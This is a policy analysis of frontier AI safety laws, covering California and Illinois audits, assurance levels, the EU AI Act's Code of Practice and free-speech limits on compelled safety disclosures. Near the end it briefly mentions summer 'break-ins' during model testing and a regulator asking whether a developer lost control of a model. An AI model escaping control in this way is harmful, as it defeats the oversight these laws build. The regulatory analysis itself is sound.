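The law Newsom signed creates a voluntary framework under California's Government Operations Agency, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. It provides for verification organizations with suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, and for working groups to help identify safety standards. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting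 and regulating the organizations, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. A version of the California Legislature's *SB 813* from before the final vote would have required each organization to report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than a year after its designation.

This could lead to process audits or something closer to certification, depending on what a developer asks an organization to assess. CIO Dive, a trade publication, describes the signed law as covering assessments of compliance with state law. For a frontier developer, such an assessment could resemble the Illinois audit, since SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

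An analysis for the California Assembly, written before the last amendments, described a second kind of audit that comes closer to certification, in which a system or model is assessed against an "advanced safety standard". If the standard required a developer to run certain tests, an organization could check that they were done without vouching for the model. But a favourable report would amount to a certificate of safety if the standard required the model to be unable to help build a weapon, and it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. So the standards the working groups choose will matter more than what the scheme is called.

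AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The 2025 version defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute required an independent auditor to perform, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. SB 53 requires no such audit, so a registry limited to covered audits would have had little relevance to frontier developers until California required them to be audited. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, among the supporters of that version, and technology industry associations among its opponents.

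The two laws may still help Illinois, which requires competent auditors but has no register of them. An auditor could present a California credential as some evidence of competence, though Illinois law does not require the credential.

### Four levels of assurance

Even an auditor who asks the right questions may have to rely on the developer's unverified claims for much of the answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

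| Level | What the auditor does | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and speaks mainly to the properties of a particular system | Yes; the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | No |
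| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general. This means that, for now, no auditor can rule out that a determined developer has hidden a test or shown it a false record, so a finding of substantial compliance covers only the evidence the auditor saw.

The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusion, which can be unfavorable to the developer. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond serious doubt that a developer had ignored every warning about its model. A developer that advertised "audited to AAL-2" without giving the findings would tell customers only how thorough the audit was.

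The Illinois Act does not use these levels. Its auditor's access to internal records and its review of management resemble AAL-2, but an auditor that saw only a selection of documents, in a room where it could not take notes, might provide no more than AAL-1. The auditor's task is also narrower than the one Brundage and colleagues want, which is to evaluate a company's practices against applicable regulations and the industry's best practices as well as its own policies. Such an auditor could criticise the 10% threshold if other developers used much stricter ones, without having to certify that any model is safe.

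The proposal has more than 40 named contributors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Several work at organizations that test AI systems or might sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they may benefit if audits become mandatory. The proposal's argument that outsiders need access to confidential information is still strong, because public reports leave out details that companies have good reason to protect and that most readers could not interpret.

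### Who pays and who is qualified

Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. The Act bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract may still hesitate to criticise its client. The developer can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and the Act does not limit how many years the same firm can stay. Its ban on financial interests applies to the auditing organization but may not cover an individual auditor who owns shares in the developer. However, the report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the audit's personnel.

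Brundage and colleagues would add standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A state could, for example, collect the fee and assign the auditor. There is a partial precedent in Illinois, which already collects money from large developers to run its law.

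Few people can do this work, and strict independence rules worsen the shortage. A team needs to understand AI evaluations, information security and corporate governance, and many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Barring recent employees would make auditors more independent but reduce the number available. Illinois will need only a handful of audits at first, because few companies meet its thresholds, but each of those companies will need one every year from 2028.

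Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms could pool their expertise through subcontracting and consortia. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialties, so that a firm could qualify to audit security without claiming expertise in biology. A separate non-profit body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Without such a body, a weak auditor is nearly as hard to spot as a weak search under the conflict minerals rule, because outsiders see only the report.

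Expanding auditing quickly also makes it harder to keep standards high. If a state made audits compulsory before competent auditors existed, the result might be inexperienced staff ticking boxes. Brundage and colleagues name this among the most urgent dangers. Illinois's delay until 2028 leaves some time to train auditors, though developers could get used to undemanding ones in the meantime.

### When readers take an audit for a safety mark

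The California Report warned that people may read a developer's test results as assurances of safety. An outside audit gives readers even more reason to make that mistake, because an independent firm signs it. The Illinois Senate Democrats, who support the Illinois law, accurately described its annual audits as "assessing compliance with the law", but a headline or a sales brochure would more likely call the model "independently audited for safety".

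The developer's summary is the part most likely to mislead people, because far more of them will read it than the redacted report. The developer must publish it, but the Act does not require the auditor to write or approve it. A developer might truthfully write that "independent auditors confirmed our compliance with Illinois's AI safety law" and leave customers to conclude that the model had passed a safety inspection.

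The ban on misleading statements gives some protection against developers overstating what an audit found. If a developer wrote that its audit proved the model could not help with biological weapons, it would be making a false claim about catastrophic risk, and could hardly call that claim reasonable after reading the audit. Vaguer claims would be harder to challenge. A short compulsory notice at the top of both the summary and the report would help, such as "The auditor did not assess whether this model is safe to use."

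Brundage and colleagues favour a standard structure for audit reports, in which the auditor states the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. Under their proposal, companies could publish redacted reports, but boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full version, which goes further than Illinois does.

They also think audit findings should expire, because companies constantly change their models and the surrounding software, and a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. An auditor should list the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings should lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. New releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews, with automated monitoring in between. Illinois requires only a yearly audit, so a developer could release a new model the day after its auditor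 signed the report and keep displaying that report until the next one.

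## The European Union: reports that must argue that risk is acceptable

An Illinois auditor can confirm that a developer followed its plan without asking whether the plan's risk threshold made sense. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models must also defend the threshold. Those that follow the code of practice must explain to a regulator in writing why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The regulator can reject the explanation later, but developers do not need the regulator's approval to release a model.

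### Four duties under Article 55

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, could spread widely and would significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

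Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, requires developers of these models to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release and use
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models
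- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. They govern conduct as well as disclosure, so a developer that truthfully reported running no tests would be in breach. A developer that finds a danger must also reduce it, which goes further than a duty of inquiry. But the article does not state how much risk may remain.

### The framework and the risk assessment

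The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. Independent experts led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, which covers the duties in Article 55. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

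A signatory first writes a framework. For each main risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It must also forecast when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. At least once a year, it must assess whether staff have followed the framework and whether it is adequate for the risks.

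The signatory then assesses each model. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It also has to look for others, such as threats to privacy or critical infrastructure. For each risk, it develops scenarios of how harm might occur, tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate".

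### Deciding that the risk is acceptable

Next, the signatory applies its own criteria to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if they are all acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and repeat the assessment.

The decision must include a safety margin to account for tests that missed some of a model's abilities, improvements after the assessment, and people bypassing the safeguards. The developer chooses the size of the margin but must justify it.

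These rules would cause trouble for the Illinois developer that adds safeguards only if at least 10% of its model's answers about biological weapons are harmful. Its model gave 12 harmful answers out of 300 (4%), but the developer asked each question only once, in plain wording. If better elicitation typically triples the rate of harmful answers, the true rate could be about 12%, so a reasonable margin would put the model over the threshold. The developer would also have to justify the 10% threshold, and its 300 plain questions would probably not count as state-of-the-art testing.

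### The Model Report

The signatory sets out its decision in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how the signatory decided to proceed.

The report must also contain the evidence. The signatory has to give all relevant test results, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and describe what it did to draw out the model's abilities. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. California lets developers leave most of this out of their public summaries.

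If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it cannot delay sending its reasons for proceeding. For about three weeks after a release, the AI Office might therefore have the developer's argument but not the test results behind it.

The public sees much less than the regulator.

| Information | What the AI Office receives | What the developer must publish |
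|---|---|---|
| Framework | The full text, unredacted | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | The full text, except where national security law requires redactions | A summary, on the same condition, with broad descriptions of the results and safeguards |
| Detailed records of tests and safeguards | Whatever it requests, for at least ten years after release | Nothing |
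| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing |

Developers may leave out of the summaries sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. The Act requires the Commission to keep what it receives confidential. The EU's regulator can therefore learn far more about a model than California's officials can. European readers, however, may have to rely on what developers publish to comply with California's law.

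The Model Report must also describe how the developer uses the model to build, oversee or test other models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the Code does not specify which details of this internal use developers should disclose or publish. Because the report is due when a model goes on the market, a model kept for the developer's own staff may never have one.

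### High-risk systems and the CE marking

The AI Act does require certification, but for a different group of products, which it calls high-risk AI systems. These are systems that companies use for certain sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, or build into certain regulated products, such as lifts, as safety components. Before selling a high-risk system, the company must carry out a conformity assessment, checking the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It then signs a declaration that the system meets them and attaches the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods in Europe.

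For most of the sensitive purposes on the Act's list, the company does the assessment itself. A notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised, takes part for some biometric systems and for products whose own safety laws require it. The declaration is a certification whether or not a notified body takes part, so it is false if, for example, recruitment software does not keep the required records.

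Companies do not have to do this yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties in a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for AI used for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The developer of a frontier model must conclude that the risk is acceptable and defend that conclusion, which is more than disclosure requires. But it does not declare that the model meets a safety standard set by law, and the model carries no CE marking. The developer is judged mainly on how well it assessed the risk and whether it acted on what it found. A disaster after release would not in itself prove a breach. The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, according to Mondaq's *The European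 Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, so a developer that reasoned carefully but was wrong should avoid a fine. The Commission could still make it add safeguards or restrict the model.

### Is a conclusion worth asking for?

Test results alone do not explain why a developer decided to release a model. A developer could report 12 harmful answers and never say why it thought that tolerable. Stelling and colleagues argue that developers who state no limit on acceptable risk still set one through their choice of safeguards, but outsiders can hardly examine it. Stating the limit also makes it obvious when a company later relaxes it.

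A written argument lets the regulator challenge particular steps. The duty to list the conditions under which the argument would fail is especially useful. If a developer writes that its case depends on a filter that nobody has bypassed, and someone then bypasses it, the developer has to update its report and cannot easily claim that the bypass changes nothing.

The main objection is that the developer writes the report when it already wants to release the model. It chooses the tiers, the margin and much of the evidence, and it can choose them to justify a planned launch. All twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several companies measured their risk against that of competitors, which could lower standards across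 the industry. The Code's measurable tiers should prevent the vaguest wording, but a developer can still set a tier too high.

Requiring a conclusion also discourages developers from admitting doubt. Under the conflict minerals rule, a manufacturer that cannot trace its tin can say so and still comply. But a signatory that cannot tell whether its model's risk is acceptable is not allowed to release the model, so it has a reason to sound more certain than its tests justify.

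To counter this, the Code requires signatories to involve independent evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article. After release, signatories must generally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

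With the raw results and outside reports, the AI Office can check the developer's argument or ignore it and reach its own view. The public may get only the developer's conclusion and summary, so advocacy is more likely to mislead them. Requiring a conclusion therefore makes most sense when readers have the evidence, the expertise to judge it and the power to reject the developer's conclusion.

### Enforcement since August 2026

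The Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

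The AI Office sent its first requests for information that month. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and calls them legally binding. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Its author, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, warns that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. A developer of a general-purpose model risks a fine if its answer is incomplete or misleading or, according to Mondaq, if it ignores a request.

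Most leading developers have signed the Code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Article 55 still applies to Meta's most powerful models. A developer outside the Code must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means", so it has to justify its method as well as its results. Once the EU publishes official technical standards, developers that follow them will be presumed to comply with the duties those standards cover.

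It is less certain that the AI Office can examine all these arguments properly. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put its staff at about 125 in October. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had endorsed a call for 200 people to implement the Act, half of them in the office's AI safety unit. The Commission has also had trouble getting access to models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that in May, before its powers began, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without securing access. It tested the model only after months of delay following US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

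The AI Office can also learn about problems through a confidential tool for whistleblowers. It launched the tool, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), a year after the drafters of the safety chapter recommended a dedicated channel.

### Do the rules cover a model under test?

Euronews reported that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, though Constantin (2026), who describes the report in *AI must remain under human direction*, could not independently verify it. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

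The companies may have a strong defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and the break-ins happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected. But the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

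Article 55 gives the Commission some support because it covers risks that stem from a model's development, but it applies only to models that meet the definition. It could plausibly cover new tests of a model already on sale. It is harder to apply to a model the developer has never released.

The Code is clearer. Signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. If that commitment covered the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 26 July, five days after it publicly disclosed its role. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act to impose a fine.

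The European Commission has published guidelines on how it will interpret and enforce the Act, but they are not legally binding. As its *General FAQ* acknowledges, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a developer that the Commission fined over a test could ask the Court to decide whether the Act applied.

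## Free-speech limits on what a developer can be made to say

The EU's code requires developers to argue in writing that a model's remaining risk is acceptable. An American state that copied this duty would probably have to defend it under the First Amendment, which protects companies as well as people and includes the right to stay silent. Courts usually let the government make a company state a plain fact about its product, such as the calories in a sandwich. They are much more suspicious of a law that makes a company state an opinion it may not share, such as that its product is bad for society.

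The difference comes from why courts protect commercial speech. The Supreme Court began to do so in 1976, mainly because information about products is useful to buyers. A company has a weak free-speech claim when it wants to withhold a true fact about its product, since that would leave buyers knowing less. Its claim is stronger when it has to voice an opinion, because the government is then using it to take a side in a public argument.

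### The tests courts apply

The outcome of a case often depends on which of these tests the court chooses.

| Test | What it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Compelled commercial statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The duty is reasonably related to an adequate public interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* | Most other rules on commercial speech | The interest is substantial, and the rule directly advances it without going further than necessary |
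| Strict scrutiny | Compelled statements that are not commercial | The interest is compelling and the law is narrowly tailored to it |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, according to a commentary on AI transparency laws by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Much therefore depends on whether a required statement counts as commercial speech, which courts review less strictly. Courts usually define commercial speech as speech that only proposes a transaction. In close cases, they ask whether the statement is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A safety report that the law requires a company to write does not fit this definition neatly.

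The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they could still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to say so.

In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*, the Court narrowed this test. California had required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost services from the state, including abortion. The Court held, five to four, that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion is a controversial topic.

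Unlicensed clinics also won, although they had only to disclose that they were unlicensed. California had not shown that the notice addressed a real problem, and clinics might have had to print its 29 words in as many as 13 languages in every advertisement. A disclosure requirement can therefore be unconstitutional even if the disclosure is true and simple. But the Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

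### "Not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'"

The SEC's conflict minerals rule required companies to describe products they could not clear as having "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers challenged the rule in court. In April 2014 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, struck down the requirement to use this description and upheld the rest.

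That July the full court held, in a case about country-of-origin labels on meat, that *Zauderer* covers disclosures that serve purposes other than preventing deception. The conflict minerals panel had assumed it did not. The panel reheard its case and reached its original result again in August 2015, by two votes to one.

Judge Randolph (2015) held in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* that *Zauderer* applies only to advertising and to labels at the point of sale. It therefore did not cover the conflict minerals statement, which companies made in a yearly report and on their websites. The statement also failed *Central Hudson*, because the SEC had no evidence that milder measures would work less well, such as letting companies describe their products in their own words or using their filings to publish its own list.

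Randolph gave two further reasons in case *Zauderer* did apply. First, the government had to prove that the measure would materially relieve the crisis in the Congo, and it had offered only speculation. Second, he did not accept that the description was purely factual and uncontroversial, because he read "conflict free" as a metaphor for moral responsibility. On that reading, even a company that condemned the war had to "confess blood on its hands". He thought a definition in the statute could not fix this, because lawmakers could then also define "fair trade" and make companies announce that their goods were not fair trade.

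Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented. He thought the phrase stated a fact, since a company either had or had not found that a product met the statutory definition. He reasoned that the quotation marks showed readers the phrase had a special meaning, and that companies could explain it in their own words. He also found it odd that, under the majority's reasoning, courts would review a statement made once a year on a website more strictly than the same words on every package. He would have upheld the description even under *Central Hudson*, because it gave manufacturers a reason to avoid minerals that paid for weapons.

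But Srinivasan accepted that a definition cannot always turn an opinion into a fact. If people would hear "environmentally unsustainable" as a judgement, it remains one even if a statute defines it by the amount of ozone a product releases.

The duties to inquire and report survived, though the court never held that they were consistent with free speech. The manufacturers had challenged parts of them on other grounds, such as the SEC's reading of the statute, and told the court that their only First Amendment objection was to the description. The case is good evidence of what companies thought worth challenging on free-speech grounds, but weaker authority for the claim that a state can make an AI developer report on its search for dangers.

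### Compelled opinions in California

A federal challenge to SB 53 would probably reach the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states. In 2024 that court ruled against two California laws that made internet companies assess harmful content.

AB 587 required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and how they handled such content. A lower court had applied *Zauderer* because the law required companies only to describe policies they already had. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith rejected that reasoning. A company's rules may be commercial speech, he wrote, but its opinions about those rules and its reasons for them are a different kind of speech. Whether a post about election fraud counts as misinformation is a political question,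 and a company that answers it reveals its politics even if it had already written the answer down for its own use.

California argued that the law was only a transparency measure. Smith asked, "transparency into what?" He applied strict scrutiny and found that California could have informed the public less intrusively, perhaps by requiring companies to say whether they moderated a category but not how they defined it. The court did not decide whether California could require companies to publish their terms of service and describe how they enforce them if the law did not single out contested topics.

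The Ninth Circuit's ruling against much of California's AB 587 departed from the trend at the Supreme Court, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024). Goldman, a law professor, thought the justices were moving towards treating all compelled corporate speech as commercial.

The other law resembles AI safety reporting more closely. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required businesses to assess each online service that children were likely to use, document any risk of "material detriment to children", and plan how to reduce it before children gained access. Businesses would have shown their assessments to the state in confidence. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this duty probably violated the First Amendment.

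A business would have to decide what material was harmful before it could assess whether children might see it. In the court's example, it would have to judge which posts about eating disorders were bad for a student researching a school project, and then act as a censor by shielding children from them. Keeping the report confidential did not help the state, since the First Amendment can apply even when only the government reads the report.

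The court contrasted this with a California privacy regulation that makes companies count and disclose how many people ask them to delete or correct their data. It added that a duty to measure and report certain risks of a service "might not create a problem". The duty in this case did create one, because the risk was that children would encounter speech the state disliked. A state defending an AI law would quote this passage, though the court only suggested that such a duty might be lawful.

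### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it compels speech and takes the company's trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The case is now before the Ninth Circuit.

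On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. In passages quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, he found that xAI had not shown that the law was likely to regulate non-commercial speech. He saw no sign that California planned to censor models because of the data behind them. He thought the *Central Hudson* test fitted better than *Zauderer* and that the law would probably pass it. The ruling is preliminary. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but to get an injunction of this kind a company must show that it will probably win.

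xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. On 22 July outside groups filed briefs supporting California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), with 28 scholars and civil society groups, argued for the lenient *Zauderer* test. The free-speech institute behind the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argued that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems. The appeal was pending at the last report, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the case by an AI policy group, expected an opinion before the end of 2026.

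The reasoning in that opinion will matter more to SB 53 than which side wins. If the judges treat facts about how a company built its model as commercial speech, facts about how it tested the model should qualify too. If xAI wins because the summaries are not advertisements, every report under SB 53 becomes easier to challenge. If xAI wins only on trade-secret grounds, the ruling would threaten SB 53 less, because developers can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish under the law.

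### Four demands on one developer

Suppose a state makes demands of the developer whose model gave 12 harmful answers to 300 questions about biological weapons. The ranking below is a forecast based on cases about other products, and a court could disagree.

| Demand | What the developer would have to say | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| List the tests you ran | "We asked 300 questions about biological weapons, once each." | Lowest |
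| Give the scores | "Two biologists judged 12 of the 300 answers harmful." | Low, if the developer can explain the result |
| State your risk threshold | "We add safeguards if at least 10% of answers are harmful." | Uncertain |
| Say whether the model poses catastrophic risk | "This model poses a catastrophic risk", or "This model does not" | Highest |

A list of tests records which tests the developer ran on its own product, which is a matter of fact. The developer's best objection is that a compulsory report is not an advertisement and brings it no profit. The Ninth Circuit gave both reasons for treating the social media reports as non-commercial. California could reply that the court was mainly concerned with political opinions and did not decide how to treat neutral descriptions of a company's practices. Developers also publish such lists voluntarily in their system cards, alongside the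 product they are selling.

A test score contains some judgement, because somebody has to decide which answers count as harmful. A score reported without context can also mislead, for instance if the developer switched off the safeguards for the test. In the meat-label case, the D.C. Circuit left open the possibility that a disclosure could be too one-sided or incomplete to qualify under *Zauderer*. A state can reduce this risk by letting developers use their own scoring, describe their method and add context, but requiring them to write that the model had "failed" would increase it.

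How much risk of mass death a company may impose on the public is a controversial question, and a developer could argue that disclosing its threshold for adding safeguards reveals its answer. California would gain little by replying that SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds, because the Ninth Circuit gave little weight to a similar argument about existing moderation policies. But a threshold is also an operating rule, so a developer that says it adds safeguards at 10% is reporting what it does, much as a factory might report the temperature at which it shuts down a machine. California's case would be weaker if the state also required the developer to explain why 10% was acceptable, as the EU's code does.

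A verdict on a model's catastrophic risk is a prediction on which experts disagree. California's law defines catastrophic risk by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage, but even under Srinivasan's dissent, a definition could not turn an opinion into a fact. Cautious wording might not help either. "This model has not been found to be free of catastrophic risk" would be true of almost any frontier model, and it closely resembles the description that the D.C. Circuit struck down.

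The state would have some good arguments for requiring a verdict. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, and *NIFLA* left the law on traditional safety warnings unchanged. Securities law already requires managers to state publicly whether their financial controls are effective. Courts are lenient toward securities rules, but Judge Randolph refused to extend that leniency to a statement with a humanitarian purpose. And a state that has the raw results could publish its own verdict, so it would have trouble justifying a requirement that the developer publish one.

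The three state frontier laws do not require a developer to reach a particular conclusion about safety, but a developer could object that having to publish summaries of its risk assessments forces it to disclose its own conclusion. A court could avoid this problem by interpreting the duty to cover only the tests, the results and any conclusion the developer chose to reach. After *X Corp.*, however, even a duty to repeat an existing opinion can be challenged.

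A frontier developer's duty to follow its own framework governs what the developer does as well as what it says. The children's law similarly required businesses to enforce their published policies. A lower court blocked that provision as a restriction on how companies moderate speech. The Ninth Circuit lifted that part of the injunction because the lower court had not considered the provision's other uses. A promise to test a model for biological weapons risks has little to do with moderating speech, so the duty to follow a framework should be easier to defend.

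If a court applied *Central Hudson*, the state would also have to show that disclosure reduces the danger. The case that the conflict minerals rule does so seems weaker than it did in 2015, because federal auditors have since studied the rule's effect on violence. A state could cite the mine-safety results instead, but no comparable study exists yet for AI.

The answer may also depend on where a developer sues. A challenge to New York's law would probably go to the Second Circuit, which has upheld requirements to disclose calories on menus and mercury in products. A challenge to the Illinois law would go to the Seventh Circuit, which struck down a state rule requiring a label on "sexually explicit" video games because the label expressed a subjective opinion. These rulings are consistent with letting a state require test results while being wary of making a developer state whether its model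 is safe.

### The order against state AI laws

The federal government has also adopted the free-speech objection. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might make developers disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

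The order required the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Congress created the commission to regulate communications, and its authority over AI safety testing is doubtful. The order also asked for a proposed national law to send to Congress.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress to override one. No court appears to have struck down any part of the three frontier laws. Congress has not overridden them either, though Representative Trahan's planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would override any that are less strict. Developers have had little reason to sue early over the New York and Illinois laws, which do not apply until 2027.

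Even a federal law that replaced all three would not settle the free-speech question, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. A federal rule required the conflict minerals description that the D.C. Circuit struck down.

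## How a duty of reasonable inquiry into AI dangers could be written

A law on AI testing could stay within those free-speech limits by requiring developers to disclose facts about how they searched for dangers, while leaving others to judge each model. But an accurate account of a poor search is of little use. The laws described so far differ most in how thoroughly a company must search before it reports.

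| Law | Must the company look? | By what standard? | What must it report? | To whom? | Who checks? | What is a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict minerals rule | Yes | Reasonable design, good faith | Its search and conclusion | SEC and the public | An auditor, for due diligence only | A poor inquiry; a missing or false report |
| Mine-safety duty | No, inspectors do | None | Each mine's safety record | Investors | Anyone, using the inspectors' database | Missing or false figures |
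| Securities law | Mainly into its finances | Effective financial controls | Risks that matter to investors | Investors | Auditors, the SEC and courts | A misleading statement; a missing disclosure |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Yes | Reasonable care | The model's risks and how it verified compliance | Attorney General | A yearly auditor | Careless testing; release at unreasonable risk |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | As far as its own framework promises | Its own | Framework, test summaries, incidents | The public and the state | Attorneys general; in Illinois, also a yearly auditor | A missing or false report; a departure from the framework |
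| EU rules | Yes | State of the art | Under the code, why the remaining risk is acceptable | AI Office, with summaries for the public | AI Office and outside evaluators | Failure to test, reduce risk or report |

A company breaches any of the six if it hides or falsifies what it must report. None requires a company to guarantee that no harm will follow, though SB 1047 and the EU code come closest because they allow release only if the risk is acceptable.

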